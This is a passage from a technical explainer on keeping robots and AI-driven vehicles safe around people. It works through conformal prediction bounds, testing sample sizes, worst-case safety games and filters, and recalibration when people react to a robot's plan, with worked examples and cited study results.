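Published coverage figures can refer to either kind of guarantee. The main 95% figure in *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026), a method for forecasting body movements, applies to each joint at each moment separately, though the method can optionally calibrate whole trajectories. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) uses one score for each trajectory, but its guarantee covers only the objects and times that the designer lists, not the moments in between. When a prediction is missing, it sensibly assumes that the object could be anywhere.

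### When people or places change

Records from weekday mornings may not be exchangeable with encounters on a Saturday night. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect failures in a two-armed robot, lists reasons why a guarantee may not hold strictly after deployment: changes in the surroundings, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

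If the mix of situations has changed, the designer can reweight the records, but this works only if people in the same situation still act as they did before. Suppose children are 5% of the people in the data but 50% of those outside a school at home time. Each child's record gets a weight of 10 and each adult's a weight of about 0.53.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, doesn't need to know what has changed. It adjusts the working escape rate $\alpha_t$ after each encounter:

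$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an escape and 0 otherwise. An escape lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next bound. Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the average escape rate over $T$ encounters differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.05$ and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, the limit is $191/T$. After 1,000 encounters, it still allows an average escape rate of about 24%. It takes about 19,100 encounters for the limit to keep the average within one percentage point of the target.

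Meeting the target escape rate in the long run doesn't guarantee that the bound will contain the person now in front of the robot. The bound widens only after somebody has left it, and 19 encounters without an escape cancel the adjustment made after an escape. If no one escapes for a long time, the bound keeps narrowing until someone does, because the rule is designed to produce an escape rate of 5%, not the lowest possible rate. At the crossing, the rule would meet its target exactly if the bound contained 950 people who walked or stood but failed to contain 50 who ran. Cleaveland and colleagues consider guarantees of this kind insufficient for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars.

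*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a robot that adapts its prediction regions as it moves through crowds. In unfamiliar scenes, coverage can temporarily fall below the 90% target. The robot also trims the regions to help it navigate, which removes the formal guarantee.

A designer can limit the damage by starting with a wide bound. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive inference to correct a robot's learned model of its surroundings. The safety filter starts with the largest radius it may use, calibrated on whole trajectories, and narrows it only as observations accumulate. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch that was missing from its training data. Its prediction errors rose, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle that cars with other filters hit. The errors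 rose before the car was in danger, but a person who suddenly starts running would give no such warning.

### A camera system for working beside a robot arm

Industrial robots that share space with people commonly have to meet a standard that allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) tried to reach that level with conformal prediction. Two cameras locate 13 of a person's joints, and a neural network predicts where each will be at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds. A sphere surrounds each predicted position and is larger where the network is less certain. The robot starts a movement only if it could stop before touching any region the person might occupy.

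They calibrated the spheres to 99.99% for each joint at each moment. They also tried a single score for the whole prediction, and compared both with regions based on the 2 m/s limit from ISO 13855.

| Method | Median volume | Predictions with at least one miss | Upper limit on dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO speed limit | 0.686 m³ | 0.287% | 0.16 |
| Separate calibration | 0.090 m³ | 1.30% | 0.95 |
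| One score for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0.046% | 0.02 |
| No conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 18.0% | 16,100 |

Separate calibration made the typical region 7.6 times smaller than the ISO one. Its miss rate for individual joints was 0.016%, somewhat above the intended 0.01%. Because each prediction contains 130 joint positions, 1.3% of predictions had at least one miss. Calibrating with a single score reduced this to 0.046%. The resulting regions were still typically smaller than the ISO ones, although the largest were bigger.

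Most misses are harmless because the robot isn't nearby. To estimate how many would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, with a person in its path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. With separate calibration, 265 billion placements produced four dangerous contacts. From this they concluded, with 99.999% confidence, that there would be fewer than 0.95 dangerous contacts per million hours.

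That confidence applies to a narrow set of movements. The calibration data came from half of one person's recordings and the test data from one other person, so the calculation provides little evidence of how much people differ. Thumm and colleagues also removed test movements faster than 2 m/s, which include the ones most likely to surprise a robot. Random placement assumes that sudden movements are no more common near the robot than elsewhere, but people may move suddenly because they are near it, for example to catch a falling part. Thumm and colleagues say the result is necessary but not sufficient for certification, which also requires measures such as protection against hardware and software faults. In trials with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it.

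### Testing the finished bound

A designer should test a calibrated bound on encounters not used to build it. If the true escape rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no escapes in $n$ independent encounters would be $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at 2,995. About 3,000 encounters without an escape therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. One escape in 3,000 encounters raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%, and the designer would need about 4,750 encounters with only one escape to bring the limit back below 0.1%.

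A bound needs to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true escape rate is exactly at the 0.1% limit, it has only a one in twenty chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without an escape. To pass nine times in ten, a bound needs a true escape rate of about 0.0035%. A bound with 95% coverage would produce about 150 escapes in 3,000 encounters, so calibrating to 95% isn't enough to pass this test.

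The sample size has to be the number of encounters, not camera frames, because frames from the same encounter are not independent. A person tracked for ten seconds at 25 frames a second supplies 250 frames but only one encounter. Thumm and colleagues reduce their sample size to allow for this kind of overlap. Repeated encounters with the same few employees are not independent either.

For each encounter, the test team should log:

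- the information state, the bound it produced and the software version;
- what the person did, and the score of their least expected action;
- the robot's plan, and whether the person's action would have led to a failure under it;
- the place, time, weather and lighting, and the group the person appeared to belong to;
- sensor faults and any moments without a prediction.

A separate camera should also record the scene, because the system's own log can't include anyone its sensors missed, such as a child behind a parked car.

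The team should choose the groups before looking at the results and report each one separately. If children make up 2% of 3,000 encounters, there are only 60 encounters with children, and seeing no escapes in them shows only that the escape rate for children is below about 4.9%. Reaching 0.1% for children would take 150,000 ordinary encounters, or 3,000 encounters with children near schools and playgrounds if behaviour there resembles behaviour where the robot will work. Testing several groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. To be 95% confident about five groups together, the team can require 99% confidence for each, which takes about 4,600 encounters per group without an escape.

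When someone escapes the bound during operation, the system should immediately widen that person's bound to the physical limits, and stop if stopping is safe. The team then has to find the cause. The sensors may have misread the scene, the model may have given the action too low a probability, or the action may have been missing from the list. Adding the case to the calibration data is rarely enough, since one new score moves the threshold by at most one place in the ranking. The team should investigate harmless escapes too, because a model that mispredicts people turning left may also mispredict people running.

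Any repair creates a new bound, so the count of encounters restarts from zero. The team can replay old encounters to check that the repair works and hasn't caused new escapes, but it can't count those encounters towards the new 3,000 because it chose the repair knowing what the people in them did.

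## Planning against the worst action in the bound

An AI with a calibrated bound still needs behaviour that stays safe over multiple steps against every action in the bound. An action can be harmless now and still make a later failure unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a car coming up behind stopped traffic. If the car is 30 m from the queue and can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop in time from 20 m/s, which takes 25 m, but not from 24 m/s, which takes 36 m.

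### The safety game

Bajcsy and Fisac start from a *margin function* $\ell$, which measures how far each information state is from failure and is negative exactly when the state is in the inferred failure set. For the car, the margin could be the gap to the queue, which is 30 m at either speed.

The *value* of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from then on, if the AI follows its best policy and the person always does the worst thing the bound allows:

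$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi^{AI}} \; \min_{\pi^{H}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t).$$

Here $\pi^{H}$ ranges over every policy that picks an action from the bound at each step. At 20 m/s the car's value is 5 m, and at 24 m/s it is negative. The *safe set* $\Omega^*$ contains the states whose value is zero or more. From any of these, the AI has a policy that avoids failure forever, whichever allowable actions the person takes. Outside the safe set, an opponent choosing the worst allowable actions could force a failure whatever the AI did.

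Game theorists call such a contest *zero-sum*, because one player gains exactly what the other loses. The designer can model pedestrians this way without believing that they want a collision. A plan that withstands the worst behaviour in the bound also withstands every other behaviour in it, so one calculation covers the whole bound.

To compute the value, Bajcsy and Fisac relate it to the value one step later:

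$$V(z) = \max_{a} \; \min_{h \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z)} \; \min\Big\{ \ell(z),\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[V(z')\big] \Big\}.$$

The AI takes action $a$, the person takes action $h$, the AI observes $o$, and its information state becomes $z'$. The value is the lower of the current margin and the next state's value. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_o$ means an average over what the AI might observe, which causes a problem described below. Control engineers call this an Isaacs equation, after Rufus Isaacs. A program can solve it by setting $V$ equal to $\ell$ everywhere and then applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If the observations are predictable, $k$ rounds give the smallest margin over the next $k$ steps.

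The order of the maximum and the minimum matters. Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor, and each steps towards one wall or the other. The person can always block the robot if they choose after seeing its choice, but the robot can always get past if it chooses last. In the recursion, the person chooses last at every step, which is cautious because a robot can't count on seeing what the person will do before it has to move. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) interprets the same order in other planning problems as an opponent who sees each decision before responding to it.

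Enlarging the bound can only shrink the safe set or leave it as it was. Let $\hat{B}$ be a bound that contains every action in $\hat{A}$, and possibly more, in every state. The proof takes two lines:

1. Every human policy that keeps to $\hat{A}$ also keeps to $\hat{B}$, so for any AI policy the worst case under $\hat{B}$ is at least as bad, and $V_B(z) \le V_A(z)$.
2. Any state with $V_B(z) \ge 0$ therefore has $V_A(z) \ge 0$, so $\Omega^*_B \subseteq \Omega^*_A$.

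A designer can therefore keep using a safe set if the bound it was computed for later narrows, but not if the bound widens.

### The safety filter

A policy that only maximises the value would keep the robot parked. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore leave the AI's ordinary policy in charge and add a safety filter, which has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* tries only to avoid failure, for example by braking or staying put.
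- The *safety monitor* checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after the AI took a proposed action.
- The *intervention rule* lets the action through if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it with one that does, such as the fallback policy's own action.

Their Theorem 1 applies if the fallback policy's action passes the check at the start. The filtered system then never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the ordinary policy proposes and whichever allowable actions the person takes. Bajcsy and Fisac state the theorem without a proof, but the argument is short:

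1. At the start, the fallback policy's action passes the check, so the filter has at least one action it can use.
2. Whatever action the filter lets through has passed the check. Whichever allowable action the person takes, the next state is therefore one from which the fallback policy can avoid failure for ever.
3. In that next state, the fallback policy's action passes the check again, so the argument repeats.

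None of these states can be a failure, because no policy can avoid a failure that has already happened. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this kind for physical systems with limited disturbances.

The theorem holds even with a poor fallback policy, but the filter then intervenes more often. If a car's fallback policy can only brake, the filter has to reject any move that would be safe only if the car could also swerve. The policy that solves the safety game is the best possible fallback. With the exact solution, the filter would intervene only when the AI's proposed action would take the system out of the safe set.

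### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem guarantees safety for the AI's information state. This makes the world safe only if two further conditions hold. The true situation must always be consistent with the information state, and the AI must count an information state as a failure whenever a real failure is consistent with it. Sensing errors break the first condition. The second is hard to meet when a harm is hard to detect, because an AI that can never rule the harm out would count every information state as a failure, and its safe set would be empty.

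The theorem also requires an accurate monitor. Wrongly rejecting an action delays the AI somewhat, but wrongly accepting one makes step 2 of the argument fail, and the fallback policy may no longer have a way out.

Oh and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated four-legged robot. A learned opponent pushed the robot's body with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a trial counted as a failure if any corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. A neural network estimated the value of each state. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials. A filter that switched to the fallback policy only when the estimated value was about to turn negative raised this to 38%. Oh and colleagues attribute the poor result to errors in the network's estimates, which the last-minute switch made worse.

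They did much better with a filter that intervenes earlier and more gently. It picks the action closest to the one proposed, subject to a limit on how fast the value may fall:

$$\min_{d} V(x') \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big), \qquad \beta(r) \le r.$$

Here $d$ is the disturbance, $x$ is the current physical state and $x'$ is the next one. If $\beta(r) = 0.9r$, for example, a robot with a value of 5 can't drop below 4.5 in one step. This filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials, and the robot made steady progress instead of jerking between its two policies. (Fifty trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6%.)

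The remaining problem is that Bajcsy and Fisac's recursion averages over observations. Suppose that after a proposed action, the robot's camera will either have a clear view, which gives a state with a value of 3 m, or be dazzled by the sun, which gives a value of −1 m. If the two are equally likely, the average is 1 m, and a monitor based on the recursion accepts the action even though the robot will end up outside the safe set half the time. Bajcsy and Fisac propose this quantity as the monitor of a perfect filter, but it meets the theorem's requirement only when the AI can predict its next observation or when every possible observation leads to a safe state.

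Hu and colleagues had already used a stricter rule in *Deception Game*. Their recursion takes the minimum over both the measurement noise and the person's actions, so a good outcome in one case can't offset a bad outcome in another. This requires the designer to bound what the sensors might report. If that bound includes the camera detecting nothing, the robot may have to move as if it had no camera.

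### Two plans at the crossing

Suppose again that the person at the crossing keeps to one action and that the robot can't stop once it has set off. A plan fixed in advance has to let the person pass whether they run or walk, so the robot must wait just over 3 seconds, or 3.5 with the half-second margin.

A robot that watches the person before setting off can shorten its average delay. After half a second, a runner has covered 1 m and a walker 0.5 m. If the robot can tell these apart, it can set off then unless the person is running. It needs 3 seconds to get clear, so it is clear at 3.5 seconds, half a second before a walker arrives. If the person is running, the robot waits another second and reaches the crossing point half a second after the runner has passed. With a 3% chance of running, the average delay is about 0.53 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the fixed plan, and both plans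 are safe against the same five actions.

The watching plan depends on people continuing what they are doing. Someone who walks for half a second and then runs covers the remaining 3.5 m at 2 m/s and arrives at 2.25 seconds, when the robot is in the way.

| Plan | Walks throughout | Runs throughout | Walks for 0.5 s, then runs | Stands for 3.5 s, then runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at once | safe | conflict | conflict | safe |
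| Start after 3.5 s | safe | safe | safe | conflict |
| Watch for 0.5 s, then decide | safe | safe | conflict | safe |
| Never start | safe | safe | safe | safe |

If people may switch actions at any moment, the robot can never start while someone stands 4 m away, because they could begin to run just as it set off and arrive 2 seconds later, while it was still crossing. Waiting longer doesn't help if the person stays there, since they could still begin to run at any later moment. The robot could start only once the person was more than 6 m away, too far to arrive before it had cleared the crossing.

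The safety theorem still holds for this stuck robot, since it covers safety and makes no promise of progress. Hu and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. A car that guarded against every type of person at all times stopped for a pedestrian who hovered in the middle of the road, and it had still not got past when the trial ended after 10 seconds. (How much waiting a designer should accept over many encounters is part of choosing the size of the bound.)

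### Sets of actions and sets of policies

With five actions and ten steps, a person who keeps to one action can produce five sequences, while the worst-case opponent, which can choose a new action at every step, can produce $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. Most of these are sequences like "run, stand, turn left, run, turn right" that no single person would produce. Each action is plausible at the step where it occurs, so checking actions one at a time would not reveal the problem.

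The same problem arises in robust Markov decision processes. An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if the opponent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another, so a person can walk at 4 m from the crossing and run at 3.5 m. A *static* opponent must make the same choice every time a state recurs, while a *dynamic* one may change. A person who stands at 4 m and then runs is dynamic, because standing leaves them in the same place.

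An AI can exploit a static opponent only if it has a memory. Iyengar showed in 2005 that in rectangular problems the two kinds of opponent do equal harm to an AI that reacts only to the current state. At the crossing, such a robot needs one rule for a person at 4 m. If the rule is "go", a runner hits it, and if the rule is "wait", it waits for ever for someone who is standing still. A robot that remembers the last half-second can wait at first and then go. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's remark that reacting only to the current state is not the best strategy against a static opponent. He analysed the dynamic opponent anyway, because finding the best plan against a static one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

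The recursion assigns each state a single value, however the system got there, so it fits an opponent that chooses afresh at each step. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), one can construct an equivalent rectangular set for any problem that such a recursion solves. To use the recursion for people who keep to a policy, a designer therefore has to include the memory in the state.

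Bajcsy and Fisac's definition allows this, since the information state can include the interaction so far. Let $\Pi$ be a set of whole human policies. The bound then contains the next action of every policy in $\Pi$ that fits what the person has done up to now:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z_t) = \{\, \pi(z_t) : \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } \pi \text{ fits the history in } z_t \,\}.$$

Every sequence the bound allows is one that a single policy in $\Pi$ would produce, because after each step at least one policy still fits everything the person has done. At the crossing, the bound starts with all five actions and then keeps only the one the robot has seen. The watching plan passes the safety check under this bound. But the state must now store the history, or a summary of it, which makes the recursion harder to solve.

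The designer also needs evidence that people keep to a policy. Someone who changes their mind falls outside this bound, even if each of their actions is ordinary. A compromise is to allow a limited number of changes. Julien Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, include a model like this called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the opponent may depart from normal behaviour only a few times. At the crossing, even one allowed change makes the robot stop for a person standing still, because they could use that change to start running. If they start walking instead, they have used up their change, and the robot can go.

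The right assumption depends on what the AI is uncertain about. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift by an unknown but constant amount, while the wind keeps changing. They use the term *stickiness* for how soon the opponent's choices become fixed, and prove that when the planner sees only part of the situation, the best achievable result can differ between the two extremes. People combine both kinds of uncertainty, because someone's top walking speed is unknown but constant, while their attention tends to change. A bound could fix the top speed for the whole encounter and let attention vary from step to step.

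### When the bound widens

A bound that depends on the AI's belief can also grow after the AI has acted on it. The car in *Deception Game* leaves a Segway rider's fast movements out of the bound while it gives "Segway rider" a probability below 0.2. Suppose the person is 12 m from the car's path, and the car would need 3 seconds either to stop or to get clear. A pedestrian at 2 m/s would reach the path in 6 seconds, and a Segway rider at 8 m/s in 1.5. The car gives "Segway rider" a probability of 0.15, so it drives on. Half a second later, a new observation raises the probability to 0.25, and the bound again includes the Segway's speeds. The person could now reach the path within 1.5 seconds, but the car still needs 2.5.

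The car passed every check it made, but each check assumed that the bound would not change. The safe set is smaller under the wider bound, and the car is outside it. In the theorem's terms, the monitor was inaccurate because it did not account for the possibility that new information could change the bound.

Hu and colleagues solve this by making the belief part of the state. Their recursion updates the physical positions and the belief together, and at each step uses the bound for the new belief. If some allowable movement would raise the Segway probability when the car could neither stop nor get clear, the car slows down beforehand. It doesn't have to drive as if the person might already be a Segway rider, because Hu and colleagues assume that the evidence will come before the faster speeds. The opponent in this game may also deceive the car by moving in a way that fits both types for as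 long as possible and then using those speeds.

When the person's actions stayed within the bound, the car that planned over future beliefs never failed, while a car that also dropped unlikely types but didn't plan for their return failed in 3.1% of trials. The second car was also about half a second slower, averaging 5.2 seconds. A car that planned only for the most likely type was slightly faster than both, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of trials.

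Planning over beliefs can also make a car gather information. In one of the larger simulations, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider. The car turned left, and the person's move to intercept it revealed that they were on foot. The car could then turn right and pass safely in front of the person.

### Solving the game

The most reliable way to solve the recursion is on a grid. The program divides each quantity in the state into, say, 50 levels, stores a value for each combination and updates the values until they stop changing. Five quantities give about 312 million combinations, which a computer can handle. The fuller version of the road-crossing problem has 18 quantities, because the car also has to infer which of nine places the person is heading for. That gives about $4 \times 10^{30}$ combinations, so Hu and colleagues used a grid only for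 a simplified version with five quantities.

For larger problems, researchers use *adversarial reinforcement learning*. One neural network controls the robot and another controls the opponent, whose actions the simulator keeps within the bound. A third network, the critic, learns to estimate the value. Over many simulated encounters, training adjusts the robot's network to raise that estimate and the opponent's network to lower it. The designer needs only a simulator, not equations for how the robot moves.

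This method loses the guarantee. *Deception Game* offers none when learning replaces the grid, and *MAGICS* (2024) proves only that such training converges locally, to a point where neither side can gain from a small change. The opponent may still have missed a much more harmful action elsewhere in the bound, which is dangerous because a weak opponent makes unsafe states look safe.

Oh and colleagues reduce this risk by training the opponent further against many versions of the robot's controller, so that the opponent learns to respond to moves the final controller would never make. They also tested the method on a pendulum that must stay within 60 degrees of upright under the worst possible pushes of limited strength. The learned safe set almost matched the exact one, computed on a grid. But the pendulum is described by only two quantities, and nobody can run the same check on the four-legged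 robot, which is described by 36.

The 18-quantity simulations in *Deception Game* give an idea of how much learning can lose. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials.

| Behaviour of the simulated person | Plans over future beliefs: failed | Plans over future beliefs: failed or ran out of time | Guards against all types: failed | Guards against all types: failed or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
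| Hostile, within the bound | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Hostile, free to leave the bound | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Heads for a goal, with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

With an exact solution, neither car would have failed in the first row if it started inside its safe set. The more cautious car should have been the safer one, so its 22.3% failure rate means its learned policy was evidently far from the best. The car that plans over beliefs depends heavily on its bound. In the middle row, where a hostile person could leave the bound, it failed in more than a third of trials. Ordinary pedestrians behave much more like the people in the last row.

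### A faster method and a trial with people

Christie and Losey, in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, avoid training altogether. Their method, developed at Virginia Tech, searches for a plan while the robot is moving:

1. It replaces the real problem with a simpler one that has an exact solution, in which movements are linear and costs are quadratic, and uses that solution as a first guess.
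2. It makes random changes to the person's predicted actions and keeps those that make things worse for the robot.
3. It makes random changes to the robot's actions and keeps those that make things better, and then returns to step 2.

The search sometimes keeps a change that makes its solution worse, which helps it escape local optima. In a simulated driving task, an exact solution took more than an hour to compute. The new method ran in real time and was the fastest of the four that Christie and Losey compared.

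They require the squared differences between the actions the robot considers and those it predicted, added up over the whole plan, to be at most a single number $\lambda$. Because the bound applies to the whole sequence, it excludes a person who does something extreme at every step, but oddly it can also exclude someone who departs moderately from the prediction throughout. If the actions are speeds in m/s and $\lambda$ is 1, a person may depart from the prediction by 1 m/s on one step of a 30-step plan, but somebody who walks 0.5 m/s faster than predicted at every step is outside the bound, because the squared differences add up to 7.5. In simulation, raising $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and longer routes.

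The method also differs from the safety game more than it appears to. Its robot minimises a worst-case cost with one term for closeness to the person and another for progress, so it can accept some danger in return for speed. Each plan is a fixed sequence of actions, like the 3.5-second wait at the crossing. The robot replans at every step, so it can respond to what it sees, but it never checks that a safe plan will still exist at the next step. Because the search stops after a limited number of tries, it may not find the person's worst action.

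Christie and Losey tested it with 24 people, who built a Lego tower in the middle of a room while a small drone circled them. The blocks were at three stations around the edge, so people kept crossing the drone's path. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with an established one that uses only the simplified problem, without knowing which was which.

The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often with the new method, and people rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed slightly more circuits, though the difference could easily be chance, so the extra safety apparently didn't slow it down. Both methods plan against a worst-case person, so the trial compares two ways of approximating the game and can't show how much a drone gains from planning for the worst case.

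## Correcting for people's reactions to the AI's plan

A robot that plans against a calibrated bound predicts people's behaviour as if its own actions didn't change it. But people react to robots, as Lu and colleagues' walkers did, and this violates the assumption behind Lindemann and colleagues' proof. A bound based on true physical limits still holds because it covers every possible reaction, but a tighter bound based on records of what people did may not.

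### How a smaller bound can invalidate itself

Suppose a car predicts that a pedestrian will walk straight on, and plans to stay at least 2 m from each predicted position. Engineers record 1,000 encounters and find that 90% of pedestrians stayed within 1 m of the prediction, so they cut the car's minimum distance to 1 m. The car now takes a faster and closer route. More pedestrians stop or step aside, and perhaps only 70% stay within 1 m of the prediction. The 90% figure was accurate, but only for encounters in which the car kept the larger distance.

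Recording another 1,000 encounters doesn't solve the problem. The new data might require a radius of 1.5 m. The car then keeps farther away, pedestrians go back to walking straight on, and the next batch of data again supports a smaller radius. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025). In conformal prediction terms, the recorded encounters and the next one are no longer exchangeable once the plan changes.

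The circle can arise without any people. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which a controller has to keep a quantity above zero. Its model predicts that positive commands raise the quantity, but they actually lower it. The engineers calibrate a margin for the model's error using runs with only negative commands, all of which are safe. The controller then adds this margin, but when the quantity gets close to zero, it sends a positive command, which pushes the quantity below zero.

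(An AI can also change people's behaviour deliberately, as when a chatbot persuades a user to act safely. For the car it is a side effect.)

### Adding a margin for the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to change the plan in steps, and to allow before each step for the most that people could shift in response. The car keeps one fixed plan for a whole batch of encounters:

1. Choose a starting radius $r$ that is already known to be safe, such as 2 m. A radius large enough to hold for any plan the car might use would do.
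2. Compute the best plan that stays clear of every position within $r$ of the predicted path, and use it for a batch of encounters.
3. In each encounter, measure the largest gap between the pedestrian's actual and predicted positions. Find the radius $q$ that would have contained the chosen share of pedestrians, say 90%.
4. Add a margin to $q$ for how far people may shift when the plan changes. The total is the new radius $r'$.
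5. Go back to step 2 with $r'$.

Step 4 looks circular, because the margin depends on the new plan, which depends on the new radius. The way out is a number $\kappa$, an upper limit on how many metres a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius then has to satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|.$$

If the radius shrinks, $|r'-r|$ equals $r-r'$, and if it grows, $|r'-r|$ equals $r'-r$. Solving each case for the smallest $r'$ gives

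$$r' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q \le r,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q-\kappa r}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q > r. \end{cases}$$

This requires $\kappa$ to be below 1. Otherwise each metre added to the radius might move people by a further metre or more, and no radius would be large enough.

When $\kappa = 0.25$ and $r = 2$ m, a $q$ of 1 m gives a new radius of $(1 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.2$ m. The change of 0.8 m could shift people by up to 0.2 m, which equals the margin above $q$. Cutting the radius straight to 1 m could have shifted them by up to 0.25 m, with no margin. If $q$ is 2.4 m, the new radius is $(2.4 - 0.5)/0.75$, or about 2.53 m. It has to exceed the measured 2.4 m because enlarging the radius also changes the plan, and people may react to that change.

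The safety argument compares the same person, with the same intentions, under both plans. Anyone who would stay within $q$ under the old plan stays within $q + \kappa|r'-r|$ under the new one, and the new radius $r'$ is at least that large. So if 90% of people stay within $q$ under the old plan, at least 90% will stay within $r'$ under the new one. The car also needs a plan that keeps clear of the new region, and in a narrow street there may be no such plan.

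A batch can be unrepresentative, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues choose a stricter $q$ than ordinary conformal prediction would. From 1,000 encounters, they use the 939th-lowest gap instead of the 901st, which gives 95% confidence that the next plan reaches 90%. At these settings, a batch needs at least 150 encounters. The 5% risk of falling short applies to each update separately, so a designer who wants assurance for the whole process must divide the total risk they will tolerate among the updates.

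### Where κ comes from

The number $\kappa$ is the product of two sensitivities, $L_U$ and $\beta_T$. $L_U$ is the most the car's commands can change per metre of radius, and $\beta_T$ is the most a person's path can shift per unit of change in the commands. If a metre of radius changes the car's speed by at most 0.5 m/s at any moment, and each 1 m/s of change shifts a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m, then $\kappa$ is 0.25.

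A designer could in principle calculate $\beta_T$ from a model of how people move, but the formula compounds the worst case at every step. If a difference in a pedestrian's position could grow by 10% per step, one factor in the formula would be about 1,160 after 50 steps, compared with 50 if differences didn't grow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating both sensitivities from data. The designer tries several radii, records the plans and the resulting paths, and takes the steepest change between any two. This estimate can also be wrong, and its chance of error is subtracted from the overall confidence. If the batch and the estimate each carry a 5% risk of error, confidence falls from 95% to 90%.

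This is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same pedestrian with the same random choices under another plan, but nobody can repeat a real encounter with the same person in the same frame of mind. Finding out how people react to a car planning with a 1 m radius is also risky, because the car has to drive that way near them before anyone knows that it is safe.

The method also assumes that reactions are smooth, so that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in someone's path. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross ahead of a car may not react smoothly. If the car slowed slightly, the pedestrian could decide to cross instead of waiting, and a few seconds later they would be several metres from where they would otherwise have been. $\kappa$ would have to be far above 0.25 to cover such people.

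The car's plan can also jump, for instance from passing in front of the pedestrian to passing behind. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that $L_U$ exists for convex planning problems with a single best solution, but their proof doesn't apply here because staying outside a disc isn't a convex requirement. Their alternative skips $L_U$ and instead computes the plan for each candidate radius and checks directly whether the radius covers the resulting shift. This takes more computation and still relies on $\beta_T$.

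### Does the radius settle?

The process comes to rest at a radius $r^*$ where people's behaviour under the resulting plan calls for exactly $r^*$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each update multiplies the distance from $r^*$ by at most

$$\frac{2\kappa}{1-\kappa},$$

apart from sampling error. This is below 1 only if $\kappa$ is less than 1/3. At 0.25 the distance falls by at least a third per update, but errors in $q$ accumulate. If $q$ is never off by more than 5 cm, the radius can still end up 20 cm from $r^*$.

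The limit of 1/3 comes from the formula for enlarging the radius, which can overshoot. With perfect measurements and a start above $r^*$, the radius would only shrink, and the factor would be $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is below 1 for every $\kappa$ below 1. Real batches have sampling error, so the process may still need to enlarge the radius. When $\kappa$ is between 1/3 and 1, each update still has its safety guarantee, but there is no proof that the updates converge.

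### A simulated pedestrian and five quadcopters

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' car study, a simulated pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s, with up to 1 m/s of added velocity away from the car depending on how close the two are. The car's predictor omits this reaction by design. The target coverage was 90%, and each batch had 1,000 runs.

With the margin, the radius shrank from its cautious initial value and settled near 0.78 m, while coverage stayed on target. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 m and a more efficient route, but coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after every batch without the margin also brought coverage close to zero in the early batches, but coverage recovered once the radius stabilised.

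The collapse is so complete partly because the simulated pedestrians are nearly identical. Random variation moves them only about 11 cm in each direction over the five-second run, so a reaction that moves one past the boundary moves almost all of them past it. A real crowd would probably leave the region more gradually. The simulated pedestrians also react only by moving away from the car, so leaving the region doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. A pedestrian who sped up to cross before the car would be a harder test.

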